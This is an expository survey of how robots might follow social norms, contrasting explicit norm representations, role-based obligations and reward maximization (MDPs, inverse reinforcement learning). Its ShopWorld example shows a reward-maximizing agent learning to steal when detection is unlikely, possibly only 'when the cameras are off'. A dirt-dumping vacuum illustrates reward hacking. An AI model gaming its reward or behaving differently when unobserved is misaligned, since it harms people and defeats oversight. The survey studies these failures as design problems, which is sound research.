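# Social norms and reward maximization in robots

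## What norms and reward functions are

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behavior in groups and societies. They cover serious matters, such as theft and broken promises, and minor ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Setman and Kelly (2020) describe this range in an encyclopedia entry on how people learn and enforce norms. Many norms do not appear in any law or rulebook. A robot that works in a hospital, a library or a family home has to act where many norms apply, and the engineers who build it must decide whether and how to represent them in the robot.

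In much of AI research, designers instruct a machine by assigning a number, called the reward, to each thing it does or brings about, and building it to collect the largest total it can. Roboticists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine built this way can follow human norms. The answer depends largely on what "norm" and "reward" mean.

### What counts as a norm

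*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives robot designers a working definition of a norm. A norm is an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction (prevalence) and demand that each other follow it (normative demand). The instruction may be a prescription (what one must do), a prohibition (what one must not do) or a permission (what one may do), and the demand can range from weak ("suggested") to strong ("required"). People often criticize or shun those who break a norm, but the definition does not include punishment, so a community that never needed to punish anyone would still have the norm.

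Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of anyone else, so Malle and colleagues class it as a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because customers expect it of one another and will probably object if someone walks straight to the counter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports a similar view from Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, who say norms differ from other social practices because people hold each other accountable for keeping them.

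An observer cannot tell whether a behavior is a norm just from how common it is. In another example from Malle and colleagues, many visitors to the beach on a hot day eat ice cream and many queue to buy it, but only queuing is a norm. The evidence is that each customer would rather not wait, waiting benefits the other customers, and people scold anyone who cuts in.

Habits need a slightly different test. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Bicchieri (2006) asks whether people would carry on if everybody else stopped. Someone who brushes their teeth every morning would, because they have their own reasons, such as hygiene and the taste of mint. The people of Pittsburgh wear coats in winter because it is cold. They also expect one another to wear coats, and a neighbor without one causes surprise, but this expectation is only a prediction and gives nobody a reason to wear a coat. In *Diagnosing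 Norms* (2016), Bicchieri warns that the same practice can be a custom in one population and a social norm in another, so watching what people do may not be enough to tell the two apart.

Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity are broader than norms. They apply to many actions across many contexts, whereas a norm specifies what to do in one kind of situation. Fairness may well be the purpose of queuing, but fairness alone doesn't determine whether customers should line up or take numbered tickets.

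The prevalence condition is a weak point in the working definition. Bicchieri allows a rule to be a social norm in a population that does not currently follow it, as long as enough people know the rule and would prefer to follow it if they expected the same of others. One of her cases comes from Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and so create a debt. They also hunted alone to escape the duty to share. A norm of reciprocity clearly shaped what they did, though hardly anyone was reciprocating. One could defend the definition on the grounds that the Ik never broke the rule and only made sure it never applied. Even so, a robot that estimated norms from visible compliance would have found little evidence of this one.

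Malle and colleagues also distinguish the existence of a norm from an agent's understanding of it. To have a norm representation, an agent must know that people follow the instruction and demand it of each other. To comply with the norm, the agent must also try to follow the instruction for those two reasons. By that standard, a vending machine that serves customers one at a time does not comply with a norm of queuing.

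### Social norms and moral norms

Robots among people will meet rules about etiquette and rules about harm. The working definition doesn't distinguish between them, but Bicchieri separates social norms from moral ones. People follow a social norm on the condition that enough others follow it and expect them to follow it too. For example, an employee would not ask for a salary in proportion to education if all the other employees went by seniority. A moral norm demands, at least in principle, an unconditional commitment. The reasons not to kill a person one deeply dislikes still hold even if other people ignore them. Bicchieri concedes that such commitments can falter, and cites the testimony of concentration-camp survivors as evidence. On this account, the difference lies in people's attitude to a rule, so one person may hold as a moral norm what a neighbor treats as a social one.

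Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction between moral violations and breaches of convention. In studies by Elliot Turiel and collaborators, people treated moral violations, such as shoving someone without provocation, as more serious than breaches of convention, such as chewing with an open mouth. They also held that the moral violations would be wrong whatever an authority said, and pointed to the harm. It is unclear how much to rely on this distinction, because philosophers and psychologists still debate whether it exists and what its nature is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*.

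Bicchieri's contrast shows that the working definition fits norms about queueing better than the norm against killing. If compliance means following an instruction because others follow it and demand it, then a person who refrains from killing out of conviction is not complying with a norm. This matters little for a robot in a café but more for one that could injure somebody, because its designers would presumably want the prohibition to hold even if the people nearby had dropped it.

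### States, actions and rewards

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes. It is part of a model of choice called a Markov decision process, or MDP. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and where people are sitting. An action is something the robot can do, such as rolling forward one square. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, since a wheel may sometimes slip. The designer makes the reward positive for what they want more of and negative for what they want less of.

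"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A Markov reward also depends only on the current step. For example, a robot might be penalized for disturbing the same reader twice. Its present position beside the reader's desk does not show whether this is the second disturbance, so the penalty is a Markov reward only if the state also includes a record of the earlier visit.

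A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state or, more generally, after each history. The agent seeks the policy with the largest expected total reward, and in that total later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor, written γ (gamma), does the shrinking. If r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on, the discounted sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

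With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 if it comes one step later and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) allows any value of γ from 0 to 1. At 1, later rewards count in full, which works well for tasks that end.

Suppose that a robot has to carry a book across a library. Each step earns a reward of −1, so the robot pays 1 per step and the shortest route is the cheapest. The straight route takes 6 steps and runs through the middle of a study group. A detour around the group takes 10 steps, 4 more. The designer adds a penalty, p, which the robot pays once if it disturbs the group. With γ at 1, the two totals are:

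- straight through: −6 − p
- around the group: −10

The straight route has the higher total when 6 + p is less than 10, so when p is below 4. With a penalty of 3 the robot cuts through the group, and with a penalty of 5 it goes around. At 4 the routes tie. The length of the room doesn't affect the choice, because extra distance common to both routes lowers both totals by the same amount.

Discounting would change the break-even penalty. If γ were 0.9 and the disturbance came on the third step, the penalty would count for 81 percent of its full value, while the four extra steps at the end of the detour would together reduce the return by about 1.83. The robot would then cut through the group for any penalty below about 2.26, compared with 4 without discounting.

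In this example the designer chose the numbers, but in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) the machine infers them. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and finds a policy by trial and error. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's reason for not simply copying the behavior, which is that the reward function is the more "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. If somebody moved the shelves in a library, a robot that had only memorized a librarian's path could no longer rely on it, but a robot with the librarian's reward function could plan a new path.

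Many reward functions fit the same behavior, a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy. A robot that watches a librarian take the four extra steps around the study group can infer that the librarian's penalty for disturbing it is at least 4, but it can't tell from that walk whether the penalty is 5 or 500. A reward function that gives zero for everything also fits, since it makes all routes equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates, preferring reward functions under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

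### How the dispute began

IRL entered the discussion of machine ethics as one suggestion among many. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out an agenda for AI that does what people want it to do, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. They listed badly chosen objectives among the dangers. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container, and whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. They thought it impractical to write better objectives by hand for machines that act across many domains. A utility function that captured a whole body of law seemed to them far out of reach, and they thought a literal version would work badly anyway, because law relies on people to apply it flexibly. They wanted research on systems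 that acquire values while running, and wrote that IRL "may offer a viable approach".

That sentence was hedged, and within months Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley had published a more careful proposal. They formally defined value alignment, the problem of making a machine's objectives match those of the people around it, and found two flaws in plain IRL. A robot that adopts the reward function it infers from a person's mornings will try to get coffee for itself, when its goal should be for the person to have coffee. Plain IRL also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, which rules out slowing down to teach. Their remedy treats the person and the robot as partners in a game. Both receive the person's reward, but at the start only the person knows what it is. The robot learns the reward function differently but still maximizes reward.

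In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) of Tufts University responded to the 2016 agenda and to a press interview in which Russell had spoken of small "gaps" in what IRL could teach. They judged IRL by itself inadequate for machines that act among people, and called for robots that represent norms explicitly. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, had already proposed that robots in social roles must be able to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. Russell and colleagues' long-term worry was very capable systems with the wrong goals, while the Tufts group had in mind a robot sharing a space with people who expect it to explain itself.

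Researchers now hold four main positions. Some want robots to have explicit norms that they can look up, reason with, state and revise. Others derive what a robot owes people from its role, such as nurse, guest or assistant. A third group argues that maximizing the right reward is enough to produce social behavior along with everything else, and a fourth combines explicit norms with reward maximization in one system. They disagree about whether a reward function can express a norm, whether a robot must be able to state its norms and reason with them, whether people judge robots by norms or by outcomes, and how well current robots and AI models follow norms that nobody has told them.

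## The case for giving robots an explicit representation of norms

The case for explicit norms begins with human psychology. Seeing a library brings to mind the rule about being quiet, and seeing garbage on a floor can bring to mind the rule against littering. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, infer that people store norms in memory and that relevant surroundings activate them. With Paul Bello, Thomas Arnold and other collaborators, they argue that a robot living among people needs to store norms too.

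### Norms as the basis of moral competence

Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, argue that any robot that collaborates with, looks after or helps people must have moral competence. They divide it into four components:

- a system of norms, with the language and concepts needed to communicate about them
- moral cognition and affect
- moral decision making and action
- moral communication

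*Think and Do the Right Thing*, a companion paper by Scheutz and Malle from the same year, describes these in more detail. The robot needs concepts such as "obligatory" and "forbidden", and some knowledge of what usually happens to people who break a norm. Moral cognition includes noticing when a person or the robot itself breaks a norm, and working out who is to blame. A model of emotions such as resentment would help the robot predict how people will react. When it plans, it has to distinguish intended harm from harm that is an unavoidable side effect of a legitimate action. Moral communication covers explaining and justifying what it did.

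A robot can't detect a violation without a norm to compare the behavior with, or cite a rule it doesn't have. The main attraction of storing norms explicitly is that a robot can use the same record for judgment, action and conversation. A policy that happened to produce the right behavior would handle action but not judgment or conversation.

### Six properties of human norms

In 2019 Malle and colleagues identified six properties of human norms and asked what each would require of a machine.

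Each type of norm has a different role in planning. A prescription gives the robot a goal, with a priority that depends on how strongly the community demands it. A permission leaves an existing goal in place. A prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal if doing so would involve a prohibited action or consequence. Comparing every possible action with every prohibition would soon overwhelm the planner, so Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot plan mainly from the prescriptions for its present context, which should be few. If someone gives the robot a goal outside those prescriptions, it can ask before going ahead.

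This shortcut works only if norms are specific to contexts. In preliminary research, Malle's team asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom and a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they named applied to only one context. A robot must therefore recognize where it is, what time it is, what kind of event is happening, who is present in what role, and what its own role is. It could identify the scene as a whole and then load the norms for it. Alternatively, single features, such as someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, could each activate their own norms without the robot having to identify the scene. In 2019 the team thought that machines could not recognize the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what in which role.

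*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) reports lower figures than 95%. In the study, 80 people each saw pictures of four of the eight scenes. For each picture, they had up to a minute to type what one is supposed to do there or, in the other half of the study, what one is not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most frequent answers of each kind for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions (46%).

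In a second study, 100 people judged whether a given norm fitted a scene. They accepted nearly all the prescriptions that others had named for that scene, but also about half of those named for different scenes. The first task measures which norms come to mind in a place, but far more norms apply there. A short list of prescriptions might still guide most of what a robot does in a room, but the robot would need to keep following many of its prohibitions in other rooms too.

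Norms also differ in prevalence. In the preliminary research, the prevalence of the top eight norms for a scene ranged from 94% to 21%. These percentages seem to be the share of people who named each norm, which is only a rough guide to how many follow it. Malle and colleagues propose that the designer supply a starting estimate of each norm's prevalence, which the robot then revises by watching people and asking them.

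The strength of the demand varies too. Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, ran four studies in which English speakers ranked or rated words for how strongly they prescribe or prohibit an action. People largely agreed on the order. The final study produced five distinct levels on each side, with these mean ratings on a scale from 1 to 11:

| Prescriptions | Mean | Prohibitions | Mean |
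|---|---|---|---|
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |

A robot would have to estimate the strength of a community's demand for a norm from how consistently people comply, how forcefully they voice the demand and how severely they respond to violations. It can't infer this from compliance alone, because when norms are changing, people sometimes keep insisting on a rule that fewer and fewer of them follow. And when a norm benefits those who follow it, most people may comply with little insistence from others.

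Differences in how strongly norms demand compliance matter most when norms conflict and every available action breaks at least one. The robot should then choose the action whose violations are least serious overall. Malle and colleagues point to an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz that does this with norms written in temporal logic, giving more weight to stronger norms and to violations that last longer.

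The last property is structure. Malle's team suspects that the norms for a context form a network, with strong or widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones around them. In the preliminary research, the norms that people named first for a scene also tended to be those that most people named. The links in the network would represent how likely two norms are to come up in the same context. A robot could use these links to identify its context, because a few active norms would narrow down the possibilities, and the robot could then check for other norms expected in each remaining context. The team acknowledges that little is known about how human norm networks are organized, so this is the most speculative of the six properties.

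### Putting a number on a norm

Designers have often written norms in logic as "if context C holds, then action A is obligatory". But an ordinary logical if-then statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so "if you are in a library, you must shout" would be true for a robot that never enters a library. Malle and colleagues prefer to write a norm as 𝔻(A, C), where 𝔻 is a deontic operator, which expresses duty or permission and relates the action directly to the context.

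In classical deontic logic, an action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Malle and colleagues let the deontic operator take any value from 0 to 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 means optional and 1 means prescribed. Shouting in a library might get 0.05, and returning a borrowed book 0.95. They also report a proposal to treat prevalence as the uncertainty around the value, expressed as a confidence interval. Two norms could then share a value of 0.9 but have different intervals, such as 0.85 to 0.95 and 0.7 to 1.

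This interval combines the strength of a norm's demand with how widely people comply. Many drivers break the speed limit on an empty road, even though the law clearly requires them to keep to it. If patchy compliance widened the interval, the robot would become unsure of a clear demand. In the 2020 version, Malle and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a norm with five separate items: the community, the context, the action, the deontic operator with its force, and the prevalence. Force now runs from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions, and the robot may be uncertain about force and prevalence independently.

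Malle leaves open whether the ratings show only an order or whether the distances between them also mean something. If they show only an order, a robot can tell that breaking an "expected" norm is worse than breaking an "encouraged" one, but not whether breaking two "encouraged" norms is worse than breaking one "expected" norm. A planner that adds up penalties for violations has to make that comparison.

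### One norm in action

Scheutz and Malle describe a robot that cares for a largely immobile patient at home. One of its norms is to get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medication. It is also obligated to keep the patient's pain as low as possible. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot offers to help the patient find a more comfortable position, and the patient asks for pain medication instead.

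The request activates the permission norm because the situation now involves medication. The norm gives the robot a new goal, reaching the supervisor, and makes giving the drug impermissible for now. Scheutz's laboratory has built a check of this kind into DIARC, the software architecture that runs its robots. A component called the Action Manager compares each action in a plan with a list of impermissible ones. When it finds a match, it searches for a permissible alternative and may request a new plan from the planner.

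In this case the wireless connection is down and every call to the supervisor fails. The robot knows that the drug would be harmless, but giving it would break the permission norm, and withholding it would leave the patient in pain for no good reason. With no alternative left, the Action Manager uses a separate moral reasoner to determine whether an override is warranted. If it is, the robot gives the drug, but doing so remains on the list of impermissible actions in future. Otherwise, the plan fails. Either way, the robot keeps a record of the alternatives and overrides it considered, which it could later use to justify its decision.

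The 2014 paper describes these as first steps and doesn't specify how the moral reasoner would decide. Graded demand offers one method. Suppose the community gives the permission norm a force of 0.6 and the norm of relieving severe pain a force of 0.9. The robot then gives the drug, because withholding it would violate the stronger norm. For a drug with dangerous side effects, people would presumably insist more strongly on permission, and if that norm's force rose above 0.9, the robot would withhold the drug. Malle and colleagues suggest that a robot might also have to consult a supervisor before making some trade-offs. This is sensible in general but doesn't help when the supervisor is the person the robot can't reach.

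Scheutz and Malle also consider resolving the conflict through logic alone, using the principle that "ought" implies "can". The robot cannot get permission, so it has no duty to get it, and on their reasoning it may then drop the rule against acting without permission. The second step is doubtful. The robot can obey that rule by withholding the drug, so the principle gives it no reason to drop the rule.

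A robot can resolve some apparent conflicts between norms without weighing one against the other. For example, a nurse robot may start with the norm of being quiet in a patient's room and later learn to announce itself when it brings medication there. In the 2020 account, the robot recognizes delivering medication in the room as a variant of the context, with its own norms.

### How people learn norms, and why watching is not enough

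Arnold and colleagues agree with their opponents that nobody could write down all of morality by hand. A robot with explicit norms therefore has to learn many of them. Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that people use to learn norms.

Instruction is the most direct way to learn a norm. A remark such as "Everybody here is making a donation" conveys how common a behavior is, and the choice between "suggested" and "required" conveys how strongly it is demanded. But signs are rare, and spoken instructions may be rarer. People also learn by watching others. In an unfamiliar cafeteria, diners look around to see whether they should clear their own dishes, and children infer norms from behavior by the age of two or three.

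The other two kinds of evidence are the consequences of an action and whether people approve or disapprove of it. Together, they indicate that queuing at the beach is a norm and eating ice cream is a preference. How harshly people scold someone also suggests how strongly the community feels.

A robot that learned norms only by watching people would miss many of them. When people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see. In a month at a library, the robot might see nobody shout and nobody wear a top hat, though only shouting is against the rules. A scolding would show that shouting is prohibited, but only after somebody had shouted. People also voice disapproval less often in societies where most of them comply, which is where designers would want to train a robot. Praise is no better for learning prescriptions, since people are rarely praised for doing what is expected, such as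 standing in line.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has a further difficulty with roles. Malle and colleagues point out that a robot using it to observe a classroom would infer that the teacher was violating norms, because the teacher behaves differently from the students. Their objection is to IRL "without further enrichment", so it leaves open the possibility that a designer could add a variable for role. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor substitute in public because it relies on trial and error. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a machine that has to learn this way not to stab people.

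Malle's group therefore recommends a hybrid, in which designers install a starting set of norms and the robot adds to it and corrects it. For a nurse's assistant, they would build the starting set from studies like the one with the eight scenes, along with training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. The robot would then play a "norm learning game", first in text and later in virtual reality, in which it proposes a plan and people from the community correct it. They can tell the robot that it has misread the context, add a norm it missed, or say that one action matters more than another. The full model had not yet been tested when the paper came out.

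### ShopWorld

Putting numerical values for norms directly into a robot's reward function can go wrong, though it may seem simpler than representing the norms explicitly. Arnold and colleagues show this with a small example called ShopWorld. An agent has $50 and is in a shop that sells a trinket for $30. The trinket is worth $60 to the agent, which can buy it, steal it or leave without it. If the agent is caught stealing, it receives a penalty of 100.

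Let p be the chance of getting caught, and assume that a thief who gets caught still keeps the trinket. The expected rewards are:

- buying: 60 − 30 = 30
- stealing: 60 − 100p
- leaving without the trinket: 0

Stealing beats buying whenever 60 − 100p is more than 30, so whenever p is below 0.3. If the shop catches one thief in ten, stealing brings in 50 on average and buying brings in 30, and a reinforcement learner will learn to steal. (If thieves had to give the trinket back, the threshold would fall to about 0.19.)

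The trinket's value to the agent doesn't affect the choice between buying and stealing, because the agent gets the trinket either way. The threshold is the price divided by the penalty, 30/100, so theft becomes more attractive as the price rises. Once the price passes $60, buying is no longer worthwhile, and the agent will steal rather than leave with nothing as long as p is below 0.6.

This reward function treats the prohibition on theft as a penalty to weigh against other rewards. The expected penalty shrinks as the chance of getting caught falls, so a robot might steal only when the cameras are off. In a second example, Arnold and colleagues use a norm as a constraint instead. An agent on a three-by-three grid can finish at either of two goals, and a norm forbids the one that is easier to reach. The agent maximizes reward only over the behavior that best satisfies the norm, so it goes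 to the permitted goal however large the reward at the forbidden one.

A defender of rewards would say that ShopWorld has the wrong reward function, because it penalizes getting caught when the designer objects to stealing itself. The designer could instead penalize the agent whenever it leaves with an unpaid trinket, whether or not anyone notices. The state already records whether the agent has bought the trinket and whether it is holding it, so the penalty requires no memory of earlier events (norms that depend on longer histories are harder to handle). With a penalty of x, stealing earns 60 − x and buying earns 30, so any x above 30 makes buying better at every value of p.

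A penalty of 31 for each theft fixes ShopWorld, but an agent with this penalty will still steal anything that costs more than $31 and is worth more to it than the penalty. If the designer set the penalty higher than anything the agent could gain, the agent would behave as if theft were off limits. But it would also refuse to take a fire extinguisher from the shelf to put out a fire, unless the designer had thought to give putting out the fire an even larger reward.

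Supporters of explicit norms want robots to break a weaker norm for the sake of a stronger one, which the robots do by comparing the penalties for breaking each. Malle and colleagues propose treating efficiency as a norm too, with a force, or strength, of perhaps 0.3, so that the robot can weigh speed against politeness on a single scale. They use force as the common measure because rewards for saving time or energy are easy to measure, while the value of keeping a norm is often symbolic and may change in new situations. The robot is penalized for violations but not rewarded for compliance, since otherwise it could collect endless rewards for all the prohibitions it isn't breaking. A reward function could work this way too, but force adds a scale that people already have words for, so a nurse can correct the robot by saying that announcing itself is "expected" and not merely "suggested".

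ShopWorld better illustrates the risk of learning from bad examples. An agent that used IRL to learn from shoplifters would learn to shoplift. Arnold and colleagues concede that anything that learns morality by observation has this problem. They add that an opaque learner is harder to correct because it doesn't store explicit rules, so nobody can add or change a rule against theft by talking to it.

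### Olson's theory of what people say

People can correct a robot by talking to it only if it can make sense of what they say, and people contradict themselves and one another. Olson's doctoral thesis at Northwestern University, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), works out the logic for both kinds of contradiction. Olson defines a norm as an evaluative judgment of a behavior, possibly in some context, and distinguishes what people say about norms from what they believe. This definition doesn't require anyone to follow the norm, so it can cover rules that people endorse but rarely keep.

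For a single speaker, Olson combines deontic logic with default rules, which are inferences that hold until something contradicts them. Obligations extend to more general actions, so if you must help cook, you must cook. Prohibitions extend to more specific ones, so "do not cook vegetables" also rules out cooking peppers. If Karli says "do not cook vegetables" and later says "you must help me cook vegetables", the system infers that Karli now wants help with the vegetables but still objects to anyone cooking peppers without helping. The system doesn't rewrite the earlier instruction, which still applies wherever the later one doesn't override it.

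Programmers of multi-agent systems often settle such conflicts with one of two rules of thumb: prefer the newer norm, or prefer the more specific one. In Olson's proofs, only the preference for the newer norm resolves real conflicts. The more specific norm prevails when the two norms don't actually conflict. For example, if you are told that you must cook on Monday and that helping to cook is optional, you can satisfy both norms by cooking alone.

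To infer the norms of a whole population, a reasoner must decide how far to trust each speaker. Olson imagines a visitor to an island where Karli says that people don't have to wear shoes in public. Demarcus, a barista whose boss has just scolded him, shouts at a customer to put shoes on. Olson uses the theory of belief functions, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets a reasoner leave part of its belief uncommitted. If the visitor thinks there is a 40% chance that Demarcus spoke sincerely, the outburst gives 0.4 support to the claim that the islanders require shoes. The other 0.6 stays uncommitted, rather than counting against the claim as it would in ordinary probability theory.

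The visitor gets the 40% by asking how often they would speak sincerely in the same position. This is reasonable for a human but awkward for a robot, which has no experience of placating a boss in front of customers.

Olson also separates what a community believes from what is right, and proposes grounding norm learning in moral theory so that a machine doesn't adopt whatever the people around it say. That would address the case of the agent that learns from shoplifters, if the designers choose the right principles. Olson acknowledges gaps in the theory. It has separate parts for individuals and populations, which Olson does not yet know how to combine. Its rules for a single speaker can also require the system to check infinitely many possible exceptions, so a working robot would have to use a simplified version.

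## The case for starting from roles and obligations

Malle and colleagues treat a robot's role as one of several features that identify a context, along with the place, the time and the people present. Researchers who start from roles hold instead that a robot must first establish its role in relation to the person in front of it, such as nurse's aide or teammate, and that its duties follow from that relationship. In their view, general rules and reward functions leave out who owes what to whom.

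Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, imagine someone telling a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot answers that it can't discuss personal matters and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This may be a sensible limit for a math tutor, but it looks like a fault in a wellness app's mental health screener. Duties can also differ between the two sides of one relationship, since a boss may give orders to an employee but not the other way round. Earp and colleagues explain such differences by four functions that relationships can serve (care, transaction, hierarchy and mating). Each kind of relationship calls for some of these and rules out others.

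A defender of explicit norms could write the role into the norm, as in "a mental health screener must not turn away a person in distress", and a designer could add the role to the state on which a reward function depends. Starting from roles has a clearer advantage when nobody has written a suitable norm. Someone who understands what a nurse's aide is for can work out what to do about a patient's whistling hearing aid. A robot gains this advantage only if it can reason from a role's purpose to particular duties, which is harder than looking up a norm.

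### Confucian role ethics

A group at the Colorado School of Mines has developed this view for robots. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) turned to Confucian ethics because they thought Western "rule-based" theories had both philosophical and computing problems. They set out the idea more fully a year later with Blake Jackson.

*Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes the early Confucian view that a person is the sum of the roles they live in relation to particular other people. Five relationships are the models for the rest: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. A designer who follows this approach first asks what role the robot has been given, and then what acting well in that role requires.

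Zhu and colleagues use friendship as the model for robots that form long relationships with people, as in elder care. A Confucian friend is demanding and remonstrates, or openly protests, when they see you do wrong. Such a robot is therefore obliged to show some concern for the moral development of the people it serves. It may have to rebuke them, even though this breaks the norm of politeness.

The group's earlier experiments suggest that a robot can do harm by failing to object. Participants imagined or watched a person in a room with two computers ordering a robot to destroy one of them. The robot asked which one, and afterwards participants thought destroying the computer was more permissible than they had before. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

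According to Zhu and colleagues, a robot should rebuke a person when it detects a bad intention in a request, because blame does less good after the deed. It should do so only if the person is likely to reflect on what it says, so it needs some model of what the person thinks and feels. They also cite a principle that the duty of beneficence, or doing good to others, weakens with social distance, so the robot would owe less help to a stranger than to a teammate. The principle does not concern the duty not to injure people, which would be alarming to weaken in this way.

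Zhu and colleagues hope that a robot's rebuke will stir a sense of shame and lead the person to examine their own conduct, but they present this benefit as a hypothesis to test. Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, points out that English-language philosophy and psychology largely presume shame to be destructive, while Confucian philosophy links it to moral growth.

### One request, three roles

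Suppose that a resident of a care home, wearing a coat, asks a robot to open the front door.

If the robot is a nurse's aide, it owes the resident care. It should find out whether the resident can go out safely. If so, it should open the door and perhaps offer to come along. If the resident tends to get lost, it should fetch a nurse or suggest a walk together. Either refusing outright or opening the door without checking would fail the resident.

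If the robot is a guest that came with a visiting family, it owes the home courtesy and has no authority over the door. It should explain this and find a member of staff. Opening the door would overstep its role, even if the resident turned out to be safe.

A robot guard has authority over the door only for certain purposes. It should check whether the resident is free to leave and, if so, open the door without asking where they are going, though the aide could naturally ask that.

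The norms of keeping people safe and respecting their freedom apply to all three robots, and their roles divide up the work of satisfying those norms. The division is less clear when one robot has two roles, as when the aide also watches the door at night. That robot needs a way to settle conflicts between its role obligations, just as a robot with a list of norms needs a way to settle conflicts between norms.

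### How a robot decides whether to accept a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built role obligations into a working robot at Tufts, using the DIARC architecture. They set five conditions for accepting a command:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do it?
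5. Normative permissibility: would doing it violate a norm?

In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues later gave examples of robots that get roles and permissions wrong. One robot follows a stranger down the street because the stranger asked it to. Another is on duty in the common area of a care home but leaves to follow a resident. A building contractor asks a third for one more plank, and it rips a board off the neighbor's fence.

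The 2015 robot handles the last two conditions with a logical rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a speaker's goal as its own if it has an obligation to carry it out and does not have permission to leave it undone. The obligation comes from the speaker's role. A supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue ordinary goals, but only an administrator can oblige it to pursue certain reserved ones. The robot has permission to leave a goal undone if carrying it out might harm any agent, including the robot itself.

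When someone speaks to the robot, it goes through four steps:

1. It checks whether the words express a wish for it to do something.
2. It checks whether it has a procedure for doing it. If not, it says that it doesn't know how.
3. It applies the rule. If the rule doesn't produce a goal, the robot looks for the fact responsible and gives that as its reason for refusing.
4. It checks whether the goal has failed. If so, it explains why if it can. Otherwise it says "Okay".

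In one demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot standing at an edge to walk forward. The command passes the first three steps because the robot hasn't yet detected the edge. The walking procedure then switches on the robot's sonar, which detects no support ahead, so the goal fails and the robot explains why. When the person repeats the command, the robot already has this information, so it refuses at step 3 and says that walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The promise creates an exception to the rule about edges, and the robot walks at the next command. In another demonstration, the robot refuses a command because the speaker doesn't have the right relationship to the robot.

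These were demonstrations, with systematic tests left for later, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand for each type of case. The two role rules only tell the robot whom to obey. The care-home resident is neither supervisor nor administrator, so the robot would owe the resident nothing. The design allows for more roles, and a designer could add a rule that obliges an aide to do what a patient needs. But under the safety rule, any possible harm releases the robot from its obligation, so a robot aide that knew people sometimes fall when they stand up could refuse to help anyone out of a chair.

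Supporters of starting from roles still want to keep norms. Briggs and colleagues suggest that robots may need a hybrid of norms and a network of roles. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams combine the two, and describe their approach as the first computational one to center relational roles in moral reasoning and communication.

### Experiments on role-based language and rank

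If roles are basic to how people think about duty, a robot might persuade people better by appealing to their role than by citing a rule. Wen, Kim and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 316 paid participants (*Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*). Each participant counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in two passages from an 1847 book about trades. Between the passages, they watched a video of a robot speaking.

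In the control group, the robot thanked participants and told them to continue. The rule-based message added that they were obligated to provide high-quality data if they accepted payment. The role-based message added that a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high-quality data. The researchers expected both messages to work, and the rule-based one to work better in such a short encounter.

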